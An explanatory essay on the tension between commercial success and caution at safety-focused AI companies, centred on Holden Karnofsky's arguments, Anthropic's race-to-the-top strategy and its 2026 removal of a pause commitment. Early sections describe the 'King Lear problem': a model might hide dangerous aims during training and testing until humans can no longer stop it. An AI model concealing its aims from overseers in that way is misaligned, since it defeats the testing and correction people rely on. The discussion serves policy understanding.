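# Balancing commercial success with caution at safety-focused AI companies

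## Why would a careful AI company need commercial success?

A safety-focused AI company builds advanced AI systems while believing that such systems could cause a catastrophe. It wants to develop and release AI more carefully than its competitors do, but it also has to keep up with them, because a company without money, staff or capable models has little influence over how the technology turns out. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and AI safety researcher, described this conflict in a February 2023 blog post. In his view, a careful company has to accept competing commercially at the frontier, among the companies able to build the most capable AI systems of the day, in exchange for the resources, influence and relevance it needs to do any good.

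The main example is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A group of early OpenAI employees founded it after leaving OpenAI in late 2020, partly because they thought that company was becoming too commercial and neglecting safety research. Frontier companies need large sums because training a leading model takes vast numbers of specialised chips in data centers. When Mathews and Goldman (2025) described the competition in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, Anthropic was raising $2 billion and OpenAI was launching a $500 billion data center programme.

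The husband in that headline is Karnofsky. In early 2023 he was still at Open Philanthropy, a foundation he had co-founded and led. The Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page describes the foundation as one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks.

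He had a stake in the question well before that. In footnotes to the February 2023 post, he disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. A few months later, in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he called the equity "significant" and added that the marriage would survive a sharp disagreement with Anthropic's strategy. He had also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He discussed the equity again in July 2025 in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that Open Philanthropy has funded heavily. The host, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake in the tens and conceivably the hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry about bias legitimate, and said that he did not care about the money but did not expect anyone to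 take his word for it.

### Racing through a minefield

The reasoning behind the bargain goes back to *Racing through a minefield*, which Karnofsky (2022) published two months before the post on companies. He asks what people should do if they may be about to build extremely powerful, and possibly dangerous, AI. He compares their situation to a race across a minefield, where every runner wants to be in front, but anyone who moves too fast can set off a mine big enough to endanger all the runners.

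The argument starts from three premises. One is that transformative AI may come soon, in the sense that developers could this century build systems that automate everything people do to advance science and technology. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky roughly put the chance of this at more than 50% within the century and more than 10% within about fifteen years. He also explained there why a small lead could matter so much. If such systems packed hundreds of years of progress into a few months, a developer who got them a few months early might end up with technology centuries ahead of everyone else's.

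Misalignment is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Karnofsky thinks that powerful systems with such aims could defeat humanity, and that preventing this could take significant extra effort.

The last premise is that the evidence of danger will be ambiguous. When a system misbehaves in training, its developers correct it, and the misbehaviour stops. They may have made the system safe, or they may have taught it to hide its dangerous behaviour until people can no longer stop it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge his daughters' loyalty before he gave them power over him. A company could run every test it knows, see only good behaviour, and still be unsure whether the system is safe, at a time when it expects enormous profits from that system.

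Together, the premises imply that a company close to building such a system may cause a global disaster if it deploys the system hastily, but if it waits, someone less careful may deploy a dangerous one first.

Karnofsky then deliberately simplifies by dividing developers into cautious actors, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. He hopes that at any given time the cautious actors together have the power to "contain" the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe once deployed.

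Caution can be a reason to compete, because containing dangerous AI may itself require powerful AI. Safe systems could find and patch the security holes that a dangerous system would exploit, watch for dangerous projects, speed up safety research, and compete with misaligned systems for money and allies. If cautious developers gave up AI development, incautious ones would probably end up with the stronger systems. So cautious developers have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but not so fast that they cause a disaster themselves.

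The argument's weak point is that it depends on separating cautious developers from incautious ones. No developer thinks of itself as incautious, and Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that a developer could easily persuade itself that its systems are safer than others' and that it should therefore go ahead.

Even cautious developers can end up racing. In Karnofsky's example, Company A is close to building very powerful AI. Its leaders would love to go slowly, but they worry that Company B will get there first and take less care. Company B's leaders would also love to go slowly but have the same worry about Company A, so both companies race. A deal between them could help, anything from sharing safety research to a merger, if it complied with antitrust law.

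A deal is much less useful with a developer who sees no danger, and over time Karnofsky came to think that this was the actual situation. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that too many of the players had no wish to slow down, and that they would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal because it would improve their own chances. On that view, the case for competing rests on the incautious actors, and the story of Companies A and B explains very little.

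Even safety methods that take little extra effort would not solve the problem. Karnofsky imagines that a safe, powerful system takes only about 10 percent more effort to build than a dangerous one. He still finds the situation nerve-wracking, because so many developers could skip the extra 10 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each independently have a 95 percent chance of making the effort. The chance that all ten make it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. Unlike a plan that depends on every developer behaving well, containment can still work with a few careless developers if the careful ones have better systems.

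### What Karnofsky asks of a company

In February 2023 Karnofsky turned from the race between AI companies to individual companies in *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, also on Cold Takes. Most of the post is about caution. He wants companies to put some of their best researchers on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to find ways to work with outside safety researchers.

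He also wants much stronger security than an ordinary business needs. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it, and may be far less careful with it. Keeping out a state's hackers is so hard that preparing for it could take years.

Karnofsky thinks that, by default, the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a company puts out, the better, because excitement about AI draws in money and incautious competitors while safety methods are still at an early stage. Of his requests, this one conflicts most directly with the need for success, since demos and papers also bring in recruits and investors, and he admits that the tradeoffs are tricky. Some people argue that speeding up the whole field is worthwhile if it makes one particular company more likely to succeed. In a footnote, he accepts this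 as a valid consideration, although his best guess is that acceleration is bad.

The other requests prepare a company for decisions it has not yet faced. Directors of a standard corporation owe duties to its shareholders, who might sue if the board held back a profitable model, even one that carried a risk of global catastrophe. Karnofsky therefore favoured structures that give the board more freedom, such as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must by law balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose) or a company controlled by a nonprofit. By 2025 he was somewhat less enthusiastic because he thought unusual governance could go wrong in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash, though he still considered it worth trying.

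Karnofsky suggests that companies decide in advance when they would stop training more powerful models, and whom they would tell if they believed a model was dangerous. They should also choose investors and employees who are likely to accept such decisions, and tell them early what may be coming. He would not want to run a company that had just shelved a lucrative product while angry shareholders and staff asked what their equity was worth.

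Finally, companies can say in advance what they would do when profit and the public good conflict. He thinks these commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail to write good binding ones. He expects only that a company may be more likely to act as it said it would.

Karnofsky gives commercial success only two short paragraphs. He says a company must raise funds, recruit, and stay relevant, for example by being able to build cutting-edge systems. Companies therefore "need to walk a sort of tightrope", constantly trading success against caution. He explains that he wrote so little about success because AI companies are likely to pursue it without his encouragement and he has no special insight into how to achieve it.

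Both reasons are fair for a short passage, but they do not address the hardest part, which is how much caution a company may give up for a given amount of success, and how an outsider could tell that it had given up too much. In his Cold Takes post on jobs, Karnofsky calls "careful" and "successful" two arguably contradictory properties, since most of what he wants from a careful company differs from what it would do if it focused only on its profits and technical lead.

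### What success buys

Karnofsky gave the fuller case for commercial success in a July 2023 interview, published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris 2023). The most obvious benefit is that a company that earns and raises a lot of money can pay for a lot of safety research. Karnofsky compares this to "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary.

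Commercial success pays for the models that safety researchers need. One concern is that good alignment research will eventually require the most advanced systems, which would be extremely expensive and controlled by only a few companies. Tests for dangerous abilities already require the largest models, because experiments on small ones show little about what the largest can do.

Recruiting brings in the people who can design such tests. It also gives people who worry about AI experience and credibility that they can later use at other companies or in government. Caution may itself attract staff, which would offset some of its commercial disadvantages. Karnofsky argued in 2025 that many of Anthropic's best people had joined because they wanted to work at a company that puts effort into safety, and that an advantage in talent gives a company some slack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,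 hopes for a "race to the top" based on the same idea, in which competition for staff, customers and reputation pushes rivals towards safer practices.

A commercially relevant company has a voice in how governments regulate AI, and it can set an example for competitors. Karnofsky points out in the *Playbook* that a company will adopt a security or governance practice far more readily once another company has made it work. If a leading company found signs of danger in its own systems, it could warn the world and expect to be taken seriously. It could also buy a rival, or offer the rival a share of the profits in exchange for enough control to stop it from deploying something dangerous. Karnofsky thinks a dominant company could do the most in these ways, but that one of several leaders could still have many of the same effects.

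The largest benefit of commercial success is further off. Whoever first has very powerful AI has to decide what to use it for. One developer might use it to make future systems safe, another to build still more powerful systems as quickly as possible, and another to make a very profitable product. A careful company with a lead of several months could use it to do huge amounts of automated safety research before anyone caught up, but it wouldn't have that choice if it had fallen behind.

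Karnofsky did not present this as a call to start AI companies. He told Wiblin and Harris that a company chasing profit and speed could do great harm by using money and expertise that others would have used better, and by leaving everyone less time to understand what is happening. To limit the second harm, he suggested that a careful company release nothing more advanced than its competitors already had. He believed it could still make big profits.

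Karnofsky also saw how easily the bargain could become an excuse. Until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten humanity, he wrote in the *Playbook*, there is nearly always an argument for moving as fast as possible and putting fundraising first today, in order to stay relevant and do good later. The drawbacks are immediate, while the main benefit is only promised. Karnofsky knew of no failsafe way around this, so anyone who helps such a company compete has to judge how far to trust its leaders. He had doubted that a company could be both competitive and careful. By July 2025, as an Anthropic employee, he thought Anthropic was managing both, but added that this might not last.

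The Cold Takes post on companies offers a practical test for outsiders. When an AI company says a decision is for the benefit of humanity, Karnofsky often asks himself whether the wish to commercialize successfully would justify the same decision. For example, companies describe training a model to avoid toxic language and erratic behavior as safety work, but customers would insist on that training anyway. A model that behaves well for customers could still have dangerous aims that it has learned to hide.

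A decision that also makes commercial sense may still be a good one. Karnofsky notes that companies sometimes act responsibly to win good publicity or attract staff, and he finds this encouraging because it means enough people care about AI risk for responsible behaviour to be good for business. But such a decision tells an observer little about what the company would do when caution is expensive. The same is true of most of the success that the bargain calls for, since a company with no interest in safety would also raise capital and try to build the best model. Holding back a profitable model, or paying for security that no customer has asked for, is harder to explain by commercial motives.

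## Does a careful company at the frontier reduce the danger or speed up the race?

A careful company can lower the risk of catastrophe by overtaking a careless leader, or by getting other companies to copy its safety practices. It can also raise the risk by giving other companies another rival to outrun.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if an incautious company leads and 10% if a careful one does, and that entering the race gives the careful company a 30% chance of leading. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20%, or 17%, compared with 20% if the careful company stays out. Entering therefore reduces the danger only if speeding up the race adds less than 3 percentage points of risk.

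If the careful company's example also cuts the incautious company's risk from 20% to 18%, the total risk drops to 15.6% and the break-even rises to 4.4 points. In general, entry helps if the extra racing adds less risk than p(r − c) + (1 − p)s, where p is the careful company's chance of leading, r and c are the risks under an incautious and a careful leader, and s is the reduction in r from the good example.

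Nobody has measured these numbers. The sharpest dispute is about how much harm extra racing does, which Karnofsky thinks is small because most rivals would race anyway. Critics also doubt that the careful company is much safer, or that its example has much effect. People argue less about the company's chance of leading, though that is uncertain too.

### What one more competitor does to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams raises the danger when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and also when they know everybody's. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams still raises the danger when skimping has a large effect on who wins. But it lowers the danger when capability matters more, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak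 team is less likely to win against more rivals.

A newer model, from Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly estimates the effect of competition. It follows three companies from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at one company ruins all three, but each considers only its own share of that loss when deciding whether to speed up, and speeding up improves its odds of winning the market. In the model, racing companies take 18 months. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4% instead of 75%.

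These figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of commercial competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The direction of the results is more useful. If adding companies doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace, each company races harder as their number grows. If each new company adds its own hazard, companies may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calibrated. When only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry is much less safe than it would be under a rule for everyone.

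This supports the critics' claim that a new competitor makes the race worse. But Gan assumes that safety effort is fixed and that the companies are equally dangerous, so an entrant in the model adds competition but no extra care. The model therefore cannot show whether a careful entrant would do more good than harm. It suggests that such a company would do far more good by helping to establish a common rule than by restraining itself.

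### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that a "race to the top" means showing that a responsible practice is possible, then letting the market pressure companies that lack it. It does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The approach relies on commercial competition, which he accepts can also drag safety standards down.

Amodei gives recruitment as his main example. When a candidate turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the new recruit to tell those companies why. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Published safety techniques can spread more directly, since any company can adopt them.

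This is Amodei's own account, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but says that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Other companies may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

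Amodei admits that the strategy contains "a real tension". A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". According to a footnote, the race to the top still works for a company that is not in front, though less powerfully. In the worked example, then, a company that takes the lead to strengthen its good example will probably also increase the extra racing.

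Karnofsky described a more practical version to 80,000 Hours and said it was probably what excited him most about being at Anthropic. The company takes a safety measure that sounds promising, works out the problems, and makes it so cheap that rivals have little reason not to use it. He compared this to solar power, which needed subsidised research before it could compete with coal. One of his examples is Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since built similar filters to block help with bioweapons.

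Another of his examples, training models on human feedback, has spread throughout the industry. But that training also makes models more useful to customers, so its spread is weak evidence that rivals will copy a measure that only makes models safer.

### How much have rivals copied?

Safety frameworks, in which companies explain how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, have the longest record. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar, and say that many used Anthropic's as a model. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks, which both did within a few months.

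Other people were pushing companies in the same direction, however. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had worked on the idea in 2023 with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and that they had promoted it to AI companies. In September 2023 the British technology secretary also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies ahead of a summit at Bletchley Park. Six did so by 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and a government paper published that day recommended "responsible capability scaling".

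OpenAI's announcement from the same week contains evidence for both copying and parallel development. OpenAI (2023) said it chose the name "Preparedness Framework" over "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model can become much more capable without becoming much larger, so it clearly knew of the idea it was adapting. But it also described a joint board with Microsoft that had to approve the release of models above a certain capability. That board had already reviewed GPT-4, which came out six months before Anthropic's policy.

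Anthropic probably made safety frameworks spread sooner and gave later ones a template, but rivals would very likely have adopted some without it. The frameworks are also poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed those of twelve companies and found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, so the typical company had not adopted most of them.

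The frameworks may matter more as models for legislation. Williams and Freund say the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But they also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

In a more recent case that is easier to trace, Anthropic committed in autumn 2026 to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September with the same pledge. A rival publicly matched a safety practice that no law required, much as Amodei's theory predicts.

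The practice became considerably weaker as it was adopted. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff work on site and review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers said this fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz was glad OpenAI had done it at all and approved of the four groups, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

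OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September. As with the frameworks, a government had acted soon after Anthropic did, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI was responding to a competitor. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, it therefore does not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from speeding up.

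At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). The suggested metric was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

OpenAI may have been following Amodei, who had called earlier that autumn for governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together. Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing perplexity figures for its models over time. Mowshowitz noted on 28 November that OpenAI had released its figures, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much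 of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The limits were still only a proposal as of early December.

Anthropic's record on legislation is more awkward for its supporters, since a voice in regulation is one of the main benefits that commercial success is supposed to bring. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

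Six weeks later Amodei published five principles for a federal law, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wrote that the law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. The backlash may have changed the company's position, or the public essay may be more ambitious than what Anthropic asks for in private. Williams and Freund had already complained in early 2026 that Anthropic's efforts on regulation seemed to lag behind its own reasoning. If a company says it cannot slow down alone, the case for its existence depends in large part on the rules it seeks for everyone.

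### The charge of acceleration

People who distrust Anthropic often point to OpenAI, which also began with promises to put humanity first. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin told Karnofsky that OpenAI had lived up to perhaps 40% of what it had seemed to promise in its early years, and that he did not want to be tricked again. Karnofsky declined to discuss OpenAI but said nobody should trust an AI company because of a single pledge or governance mechanism. He said people could instead compare all of a company's decisions with those of its competitors, or trust no AI company and work on safety elsewhere. This advice is sensible, but the worry remains because OpenAI might have passed the same test in its early years.

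Some critics argue that Anthropic's founders sped up the race before they left OpenAI. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes how Amodei urged OpenAI to scale up its language model as fast as possible but not to release it immediately. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers thought a few dozen chips were a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic also published research on "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used in training. The plan to get ahead and then use the lead for safety closely resembles Anthropic's later strategy.

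Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that others would soon have noticed what models like GPT-3 could do. He also thinks a delay in those years would have been worth less than one today, because people were doing little with the extra time. Hao's reporting counts against the first point. GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, but she found that other companies and investors did not fund scaling without reservation until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. On that evidence, the people who built GPT-3 may have started the race considerably earlier than it would otherwise have begun. Karnofsky's second point is stronger, since alignment researchers then had no very capable systems to study and worked mostly on theory.

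People also dispute what Anthropic promised. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Some people who had talked to Amodei in private expected more restraint. After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented it as better than its rivals, the writer Gwern Branwen wrote on the forum LessWrong that a conversation in late 2022 had given him the impression that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in the company, reported a similar understanding.

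Neither man pointed to a written promise, and the published statement concerns research papers, not products. Still, the restraint they expected resembled Karnofsky's 2023 advice not to release anything ahead of competitors. Two years later he told 80,000 Hours that many people thought Anthropic had the best models in the world, and he counted this as part of its success.

### Should careful companies leave the race?

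In a reply to Karnofsky's February 2023 post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that the best thing AI companies could do was to shut down their AI research, maybe for the next few centuries, until people understood the risks better. He doubted that regulation or gentle persuasion would achieve this, but hoped moral stigma would. He argued that if people came to see investing in AI companies or working for them as shameful, the field would shrink, as other fields of research had.

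Karnofsky answered that a reliable, worldwide way to slow AI would be worth considering. But he did not think advising particular companies to close was a promising step towards it. He also thought partial progress would be worse than none if it slowed only the relatively cautious companies. Stigma seems likely to have this effect, since it works best on people who already worry that they are doing harm.

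In 2025, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown but thought the overall effect would be bad. Wiblin suggested that one company's restraint might have encouraged the others around 2019 to 2021, when people anxious about AI ran all the leading companies. Karnofsky agreed in part, but still thought the effect would have been moderate.

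Gan's model gives slightly more support to restraint. In it, rivals slow down somewhat when one company does, though how much they slow depends on how the market rewards the winner. No frontier company has quit the race, so neither view has been tested directly.

### How high is the top?

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic can raise standards elsewhere, but objects that its "top" is "still woefully inadequate". He considers it a poor deal that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence as well as to the top, and induces other companies to do both. In the worked example, he would dispute the 10% risk under the careful company. If that risk is really 18%, the company's 30% chance of leading lowers the overall risk by only 0.6 points, and even a small amount of extra racing cancels that out.

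He also points to Amodei's admission that the race to the top works even when the careful company is in second place. A careful company that never led could still reduce the leader's risk by example, say from 20% to 18%, and it might speed up the race much less than one that led.

Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible to build. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Karnofsky gave 80,000 Hours a fuller defence when Wiblin suggested that the most reckless frontier company might determine the outcome. He conceded that precautions at Anthropic alone would not help much, but expected that if the strongest few companies all took moderate precautions, they could contain the rest, much as the police usually keep order although criminals follow fewer rules.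 Karnofsky acknowledged that this defence fails if the reckless company is in front.

It also assumes that moderate precautions work. Wiblin described the view that safety may take a hundred different measures, of which the world is doing perhaps half, so a few good ideas from Anthropic would not come close to preventing disaster. Karnofsky said he had tried hard to understand why partial progress should be worth nothing, and had failed. He argued that people have flawed aims too, and most of them do useful work without trying to take over the world. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic depends on how hard alignment is. If the pessimists are right, no company can get near the 10% in the example with its current methods, and a careful company could help most by giving the world more time.

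## Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause?

Pausing while rivals continue is among the most damaging forms of caution for a company that has to stay at the frontier. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

### How the original policy worked

The promise was part of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which paired capability thresholds with required safeguards. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards, for example, if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic had to protect such a model's weights well enough that attackers without state backing were unlikely to steal them. It could release the model only if leading experts spent dozens of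 hours trying to get dangerous help from it and failed.

Anthropic had committed to pause training or delay a release if the safeguards were not ready, and to wait until they were. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, has since described three goals for such policies. He wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had set in public. He also wanted to try out practices that governments could later require, and he hoped that testing models against thresholds would help people agree on how dangerous AI was. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

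METR's original proposal therefore included an escape clause. A developer could keep scaling up its models if it believed that its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had run out of other ways to prevent them, including lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Williams and Freund show that Anthropic's own clause allowing exceptions to the pause was narrow at first. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models,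 and press the US government to regulate. The commitment to pause was therefore conditional well before 2026, although the condition was in a footnote.

### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause and stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but some stronger measures, such as security that could keep a state's hackers from stealing model weights, became industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic promotes but does not promise to follow alone. Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors lacked similar ones, but now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

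In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use. The report also explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable rather than as hard commitments.

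If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models would create much of the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of the board. Anthropic must have outsiders review a report only if the report both covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk.

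Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps a limited duty to delay models that pass the same AI research threshold. Anthropic will delay such a model if the company is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and it has not matched their safety. Neither condition covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation Anthropic expects.

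The revisions between February and July were smaller. One spelled out that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit, and another let the trust request outside reviews. The July version also narrowed guaranteed access to full Risk Reports from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

### Karnofsky's case

Anthropic's official reason was that if careful companies stop, the least careful ones set the pace, which is a version of the argument for competing at all. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025, accepts this argument but says the main reason was design flaws in the old policy. Much of his defence is about its effects inside the company.

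Karnofsky credits the policy with one clear success, the Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that make it much harder to jailbreak Anthropic's models, or trick them into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized these filters largely because of the policy. Many other teams then had to build the filters into Anthropic's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies to run the same protections. Karnofsky doubts this would have happened without a public goal that everyone knew the leadership supported, but he is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

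The policy led Anthropic to invest more in security, but much of the work went into a few measures against the theft of model weights, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the policy's security standard required them to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights. Anthropic settled this in May 2025 by excluding theft by such insiders from the standard.

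The next level was much harder. Staff generally took it to mean protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much. He cites the research organisation RAND, which considers its highest security standard, Level 5, impossible at present. However, the standard Anthropic turned into a recommendation was Level 4, and the claim that Level 4 was out of reach rests mainly on Karnofsky's own judgement.

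He says that because reaching a threshold would have meant a pause, staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached one. He does not think they made any unreasonable decisions. But on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do all the work of a junior AI researcher, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

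Version 3.0 then abolished that threshold. Crossing it would mainly have required a written case about the risk of misalignment, and Anthropic had already published a similar report on its latest model. The next threshold, at which AI would dramatically speed up AI research, would have been more demanding. This weakens the sceptical view that Anthropic removed an obstacle just before reaching it.

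In November Anthropic announced that it had reached a revised version of that higher threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a regulatory filing of 10 November in which the company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once an admission no longer triggered a pause.

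Outside scrutiny may also have contributed. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

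### The grey zone and the lone pause

Karnofsky's argument against a company pausing alone depends on what he calls the grey zone, where the company can show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite considerable effort, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects future dangers to stay in this zone for a long time. A company that paused there would be asking the world to act on evidence that persuades few people, and he thinks it would look deluded.

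Williams and Freund are more hopeful about the signal a pause would have sent. They think it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that it might have prompted governments or other companies to act. They don't think a Risk Report that admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will get the same reaction. Chris Painter of METR similarly worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Karnofsky replies, in effect, that the alarm would not have worked anyway.

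Karnofsky also denies that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. In that situation, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, but both would rather stop together than race together, so an offer to stop if the others do can be useful. Karnofsky thinks, as he did in 2025, that some rivals would welcome a pause by Anthropic, which would probably help them recruit and raise money. He adds that a proposal to stop racing is most credible when it comes from whoever is winning. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he does not trust himself to turn them into a rule.

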